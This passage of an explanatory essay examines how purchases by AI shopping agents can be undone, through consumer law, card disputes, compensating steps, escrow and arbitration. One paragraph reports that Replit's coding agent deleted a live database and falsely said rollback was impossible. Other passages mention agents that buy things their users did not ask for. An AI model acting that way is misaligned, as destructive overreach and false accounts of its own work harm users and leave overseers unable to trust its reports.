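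Suppose a shopper in London asks her agent to buy a coffee machine for under £300, and it orders one for £280 that works only with capsules, which she dislikes. She authorised a purchase, and the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered. Her chances of undoing the deal depend more on how she paid and where she lives than on contract law's excuses.

| Route | Time limit | Usual cost to the buyer | Who decides | Who bears the loss if the claim succeeds |
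|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return under the shop's policy | Varies by shop | Postage, sometimes a restocking fee | Shop | Shop, apart from any fee |
| Statutory withdrawal (UK consumers) | 14 days after delivery | Often return postage | Buyer | Shop |
| Credit card dispute (US) | 60 days from the first statement showing the charge | None | Card issuer | Usually the shop |
| Bank error claim (US debit cards and transfers) | 60 days from the statement | None, or a capped share of the loss | Bank | Usually the bank |
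| Escrow | Until the money is released | Escrow fee | Agreed condition or escrow agent | Seller |
| Stablecoin or other blockchain transfer | None once the transfer is final | Network fee | Recipient, unless an issuer or court steps in | Recipient |

The statutory right fits her problem best. Under the UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a consumer who buys goods online can cancel without giving a reason, so disliking capsules is enough and nobody has to work out what the agent understood. EU consumers have a similar right, and an EU directive that was due to apply from June 2026 requires online sellers to provide a withdrawal button, which an agent could press for its user. But the UK right excludes hotel rooms and transport booked for particular dates, goods made to order, and everything a business buys. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping.

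American shoppers mostly depend on the shop's policy to undo a purchase. NerdWallet's *Ordered by Mistake?* warns that a buyer who made the mistake may be able to get help only from the shop, and often can't return items marked as final sale.

### When the bank treats the purchase as authorised

Under Regulation Z, American buyers who pay by credit card can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. According to Los Angeles County's consumer guidance, the card company must acknowledge a written dispute within 30 days and investigate it within 90 days or two billing cycles, during which the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount.

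The capsule machine does not obviously qualify, because it arrived as ordered. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. The law firm expects some buyers who simply regret a purchase to claim a problem with delivery or acceptance. If they succeed, the shop usually bears the loss, even though it didn't choose the agent or make a mistake.

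Debit cards and bank transfers offer less protection. In the US, Regulation E caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers. But a consumer who gives someone else a card is fully liable if that person overspends, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised to use it. Goodwin thinks the same presumption applies to AI agents and that the position between users and banks is "largely settled". Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, treats the question as open in *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), because the regulator has issued no guidance on whether an AI agent counts as a person who has been given the card. The CBA, a banking trade body, also thinks it is uncertain how existing rules apply. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets that nobody asked for, though it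 would be odd to call the card stolen.

Until a regulator or court decides otherwise, banks will probably treat such purchases as the customer's responsibility. According to Chargeflow, Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for whatever an agent's payment provider does, but add no new way to dispute it. JPMorgan Chase instead now blocks agents that shop with a customer's card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

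In the UK, a payment is authorised if the customer consented in the way agreed with the bank. *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) explains that someone who approves a payment with a PIN or fingerprint is normally bound, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket. Credit card companies commonly suspend a disputed charge while they investigate, but a debit card customer has already paid the money and must try to get it back. A Treasury consultation on whether these rules should change for AI agents closed on 6 October 2026.

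American Express has announced the most direct remedy for purchases like the unwanted coffee machine. According to its *The next generation of commerce*, the company would cover a charge on a US credit card if a registered agent departed from the purchase intent the cardholder had approved, provided the cardholder had first tried to return the item. The company describes this protection as a future service, although Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* already lists Amex as the only card provider offering it.

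Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. The same probably applies to claims based on "at a reasonable price" or on a dislike of capsules that the shopper never mentioned. The protection therefore works best for errors that software could have checked before buying, such as a price above a fixed limit. Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that ChatGPT Wallet was the first service to connect to the Amex system, and that its users confirm the final cart. A shopper who has just approved a capsule machine may struggle to show that it wasn't what she authorised.

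Banks and shops also need evidence that they often don't have. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one for under $30. The AI provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the three. Luitel would have every company keep the same reference number, tied to a signed mandate that the shop checks before accepting the order. Google's mandates provide part of this but do not determine who bears the loss.

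A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference that the AI provider should pay, at least when the agent exceeds the user's instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). That makes sense for the shirt, because the provider is the only company that had seen the words "do not buy it", but less sense for the capsules, because the user gave no instruction that the agent could have broken.

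### A counter-step for every step

Database designers had to deal with half-finished jobs long before AI agents existed. A database can roll back a failed transaction to restore the stored data, but a long job run as a single transaction would tie up that data for hours. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in *Sagas* (1987). *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) summarises the idea as dividing the job into small transactions and giving each one a compensating operation that undoes its effects. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating operations for the third, second and first, in that order.

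Compensation, meaning a new action that offsets the first, suits purchases better than rollback does. An agent that has bought a plane ticket has no access to the airline's database, so it can only request a cancellation and pay whatever that costs.

Suppose an agent is booking a trip with three parts. The flight costs £600 and is fully refundable for 24 hours. American rules require airlines to offer something similar on many flights booked at least a week ahead. The hotel costs £400 and charges £50 for cancellation. The concert ticket costs £200 and is nonrefundable. The user wants all three or nothing, and any of them might sell out while the agent is booking.

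| What turns out to be sold out | Loss if the agent books flight, hotel, ticket | Loss if the agent books ticket, hotel, flight |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | £0 | £250 |
| Hotel | £0 | £200 |
| Ticket | £50 | £0 |

If each booking has a 5% chance of failing, the expected loss is about £2 when the agent buys the ticket last and £21 when it buys the ticket first. Buying the ticket last also lets the user reconsider cheaply. Abandoning the trip costs £50 just before the agent buys the ticket, £250 just after, and £850 once the flight's 24-hour refund period ends. If the agent books the flight on Monday morning and shows the user the plan on Tuesday evening, the most valuable refund right in the trip has already expired.

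The rule has an exception when the concert is likely to sell out, because the agent then learns the most by trying to buy that ticket early, while it has little to cancel. At these prices, and with the other risks unchanged, it should buy the ticket before booking the hotel once the chance of a sell-out exceeds about 17%. It should still book the flight first, because cancelling it costs nothing.

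All of this depends on the agent being right about the terms. In an example from Morgan Lewis (2026), a traveller who asks for a refundable beachfront room for four may reasonably expect the confirmed booking to have all of those features. If the £400 room turns out to be nonrefundable, there is no counter-step, and a failed ticket purchase costs £400 instead of £50.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's operator sort actions in advance by whether it can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and require explicit authorisation for the last group. For the first 24 hours, the flight, hotel and ticket in this trip fall into those three groups respectively. After that, the flight moves into the last group with the ticket, so the software has to track the time as well as the type of booking.

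### Undo systems for AI agents

Engineers have started to build sagas into AI agents, though mostly for computer work. SagaLLM (2025) has a language model write the counter-steps while it plans the job. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises the system for also relying on a model to find the details each counter-step needs. A model that made up a booking number could cancel the wrong hotel. The same paper describes earlier research in which every language model tested struggled to adapt to errors and find a good alternative. Both points favour using ordinary code to carry out the cancellation and using the model only to decide what to do next.

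*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud computing faults in which a separate undo agent records everything the system does and reverses the steps if a repair makes the fault worse. In tests published in 2025, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier systems on two standard sets of cloud failures. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers the whole system, not only its undo function. The operator of a cloud service also controls the machines it is repairing, whereas a shopper's agent does not control the hotel or the airline.

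*POLAR* works out a recovery sequence before the action and shows it to the person who has to approve the action. For the hotel booking, this might read, "You can cancel until Friday for £50." That would help a user much more than a bare request for approval, because the user could see what a mistake would cost.

Recovery can create new errors. If the agent books the hotel but the confirmation never arrives, trying again may leave the user with two rooms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends treating the result as uncertain until the hotel's system shows what happened. Ordinary software often avoids duplicates by attaching the same reference number to every attempt, so the seller can recognise a repeat. But after a restart, an AI agent may write a slightly different request, which the seller's system then treats as new.

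The same study describes Planarian, a 2026 system that takes a snapshot of the agent's own files and records a compensating action for each change the agent makes elsewhere. To roll back, it restores the files and runs the compensating actions. This works only if those actions exist and succeed, and no software can guarantee that a shop's policy will allow a refund.

Users shouldn't rely on an agent's account of what it can reverse. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. The database's owner, the investor Jason Lemkin, tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

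There is still little research on how agents can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works (about 6%). None of them measured how well an agent could reverse its effects on outside systems after its permission had expired. That situation will be common in shopping. If a user cancels an agent's access because it bought the wrong thing, the agent may no longer be able to return it.

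### Making blockchain payments reversible

A buyer cannot take back a blockchain payment once it is final, so designers have tried to delay when the seller gets the money. In the simplest design, a time lock, the agent pays £4,000 into a smart contract that releases it after 48 hours, and the buyer can cancel until then. This protects the buyer against an obvious slip if someone looks at the order in time, but it also gives the supplier a reason to wait 48 hours before sending the coffee.

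Refund contracts release the money based on something other than time. The Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025, copies how hotels use credit cards. The buyer's money goes into a contract, the seller collects it after fulfilling the order, and the buyer can reclaim it if the seller misses a deadline. In Circle's Refund Protocol, also from 2025, an arbiter resolves disputes but can send the money only to the seller or back to an address the buyer chose, so a dishonest arbiter could make the wrong decision but couldn't steal the £4,000.

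Some versions of escrow have no arbiter. *Stablecoins in Agentic Commerce*, by insights4vc, describes stablecoins that stay locked until a set condition is met, such as cryptographic proof that a task is complete. This suits an agent buying a computation whose result software can check. It would not have helped the shopper with the capsule machine, because the condition would presumably have been delivery, and the machine was delivered.

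Circuit breakers limit the total damage. A 2023 proposal for Ethereum, ERC-7265, would let a smart contract delay or block withdrawals when an unusual amount of money leaves within a set period. Circuit breakers are better suited to errors shared by many agents than to individual ones. If a faulty update made 100,000 agents order the same item, a breaker might stop most of the payments, but it wouldn't reverse those that had already gone through.

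In *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022), Stanford researchers Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh proposed tokens whose transfers can be reversed for a short time. A victim of theft would ask a panel of judges to freeze the disputed tokens, even if the tokens had moved to other addresses. After hearing from both sides, the judges would return the tokens to the victim or unfreeze them. Circle's president said in September 2025 that the company was considering some form of reversible payment for its stablecoin.

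Reversible tokens raise the same problem as the innocent buyer in *Caldwell*. Suppose a thief spends stolen tokens at a bakery, and the judges then take them back. The baker loses both the bread and the money, although a baker who accepted stolen banknotes in good faith could normally keep them. Bakers would soon refuse recently transferred tokens or charge more for accepting them. For ordinary purchases, an escrow contract seems better because it makes one payment reversible without making everyone else's money less certain.

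### The power to reverse a deal

Anyone who can reverse a deal can abuse that power, as card disputes already show. NerdWallet's *Credit Card Chargebacks Can Be a Powerful Tool for Consumers* describes "friendly fraud", in which a buyer disputes a genuine charge to get the money back while keeping the goods. Shops lose the sale and pay a fee, then pass the cost on to other customers.

Agents could make this much worse because they could dispute every disappointing purchase their users make, whereas many people keep an unwanted £20 item to avoid arguing about it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects agents to become users of law themselves, demanding refunds and perhaps bringing lawsuits. A free right to cancel also lets its holder bet on prices for free, so the 48-hour time lock has the same weakness as one of the ELI's draft clauses.

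Sellers can protect themselves against some of this. A hotel's £50 cancellation fee makes the guest pay for the option to cancel, and a shop can insist on getting the goods back before it refunds anything. NerdWallet's *When Credit Card Disputes Become ‘Friendly Fraud’* explains that American law requires a cardholder who is merely dissatisfied to try in good faith to settle with the shop first. Card processors can already drop shops that attract too many disputes, and agent providers could face similar limits if their agents filed too many bad ones.

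The power to reverse a deal is more dangerous when the system's operator holds it, because the operator can undo other people's deals. Blockchain networks that froze or moved stolen money have shown that this risk is real. Limiting the power reduces the risk, and Circle's arbiter, who can choose only between buyer and seller, is a good model. A short deadline and a public record of every reversal also help.

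But making every payment final gives all of that power to whoever receives the money, including a thief or a supplier that listed the wrong goods. The objection strongly supports limiting reversals but only weakly supports abolishing them.

### Who should decide a contested reversal?

Simple rules can settle many disputes without a judge. A shopper who returns a machine within 14 days does not have to persuade anyone. But if the supplier denies that £14 was unfair, or the two sides' records disagree, someone has to decide who is right.

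Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman address this gap in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and the Courts Are Coming* (2026). McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, runs the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and Hoffman is the contracts scholar who doubted the value of reasoning traces. The AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises their argument. They do not expect the market to supply the missing rules by itself. If companies wait, they argue, courts and regulators will apply doctrines that were not designed for AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results. They would prefer that the companies building these systems agree in advance on procedures and the institutions to support them.

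One result is the Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association (AAA) helped to launch in June. According to the AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, each deal's terms produce a unique digital fingerprint, which both agents attach to the payment. Either side can later prove which terms applied, including the governing law and the method of resolving disputes. In case C, the buyer could use this to answer a supplier that claimed the no-refunds clause had always been there. The fingerprint would not show whether the clause was fair, and the AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol does not solve model mistakes or problems with an agent's authority.

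Arbitration, in which the parties choose a private decision-maker, can be quick. It also helps when the seller is abroad, because courts in more than 170 countries will enforce an arbitrator's award under a 1958 treaty. If the money is in an escrow contract, an arbitrator can decide the dispute before the seller is paid, which is far easier than recovering a stablecoin payment afterwards. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, has drafted a technical standard that would connect disputes between agents to escrow in this way, but it is only one person's proposal.

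McCormack's organisation makes its money from arbitration, so it is likely to see the strengths of that approach. The weaknesses are serious for small buyers. The Uber driver in *Heller* could not afford to start the arbitration his contract required. Confidential awards also rarely create precedents, so even a large number of them would not settle whether an agent's knowledge counts as its user's. Hoffman has observed that courts adapt old doctrines to new technology one case at a time, but they can't do that if the disputes go to arbitration.

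Arbitration is least suited to errors that affect many users at once. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that McCormack and Hoffman expect class actions over mistakes that agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions. In the United States, a company can often prevent a class action by requiring each customer to arbitrate individually. If a faulty update costs 100,000 users £100 each, very few will bring separate claims, and the provider will avoid paying for most of the £10 million in losses.

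It would be sensible to leave routine refunds to fixed rules and card issuers, and to let businesses with similar bargaining power choose an arbitrator before they trade. Consumers should have access to a cheap, independent dispute service that the agent's provider does not choose, and should keep the right to go to court. Courts and regulators should handle shared errors, because only they can order a remedy for people who never noticed that their agent overpaid.
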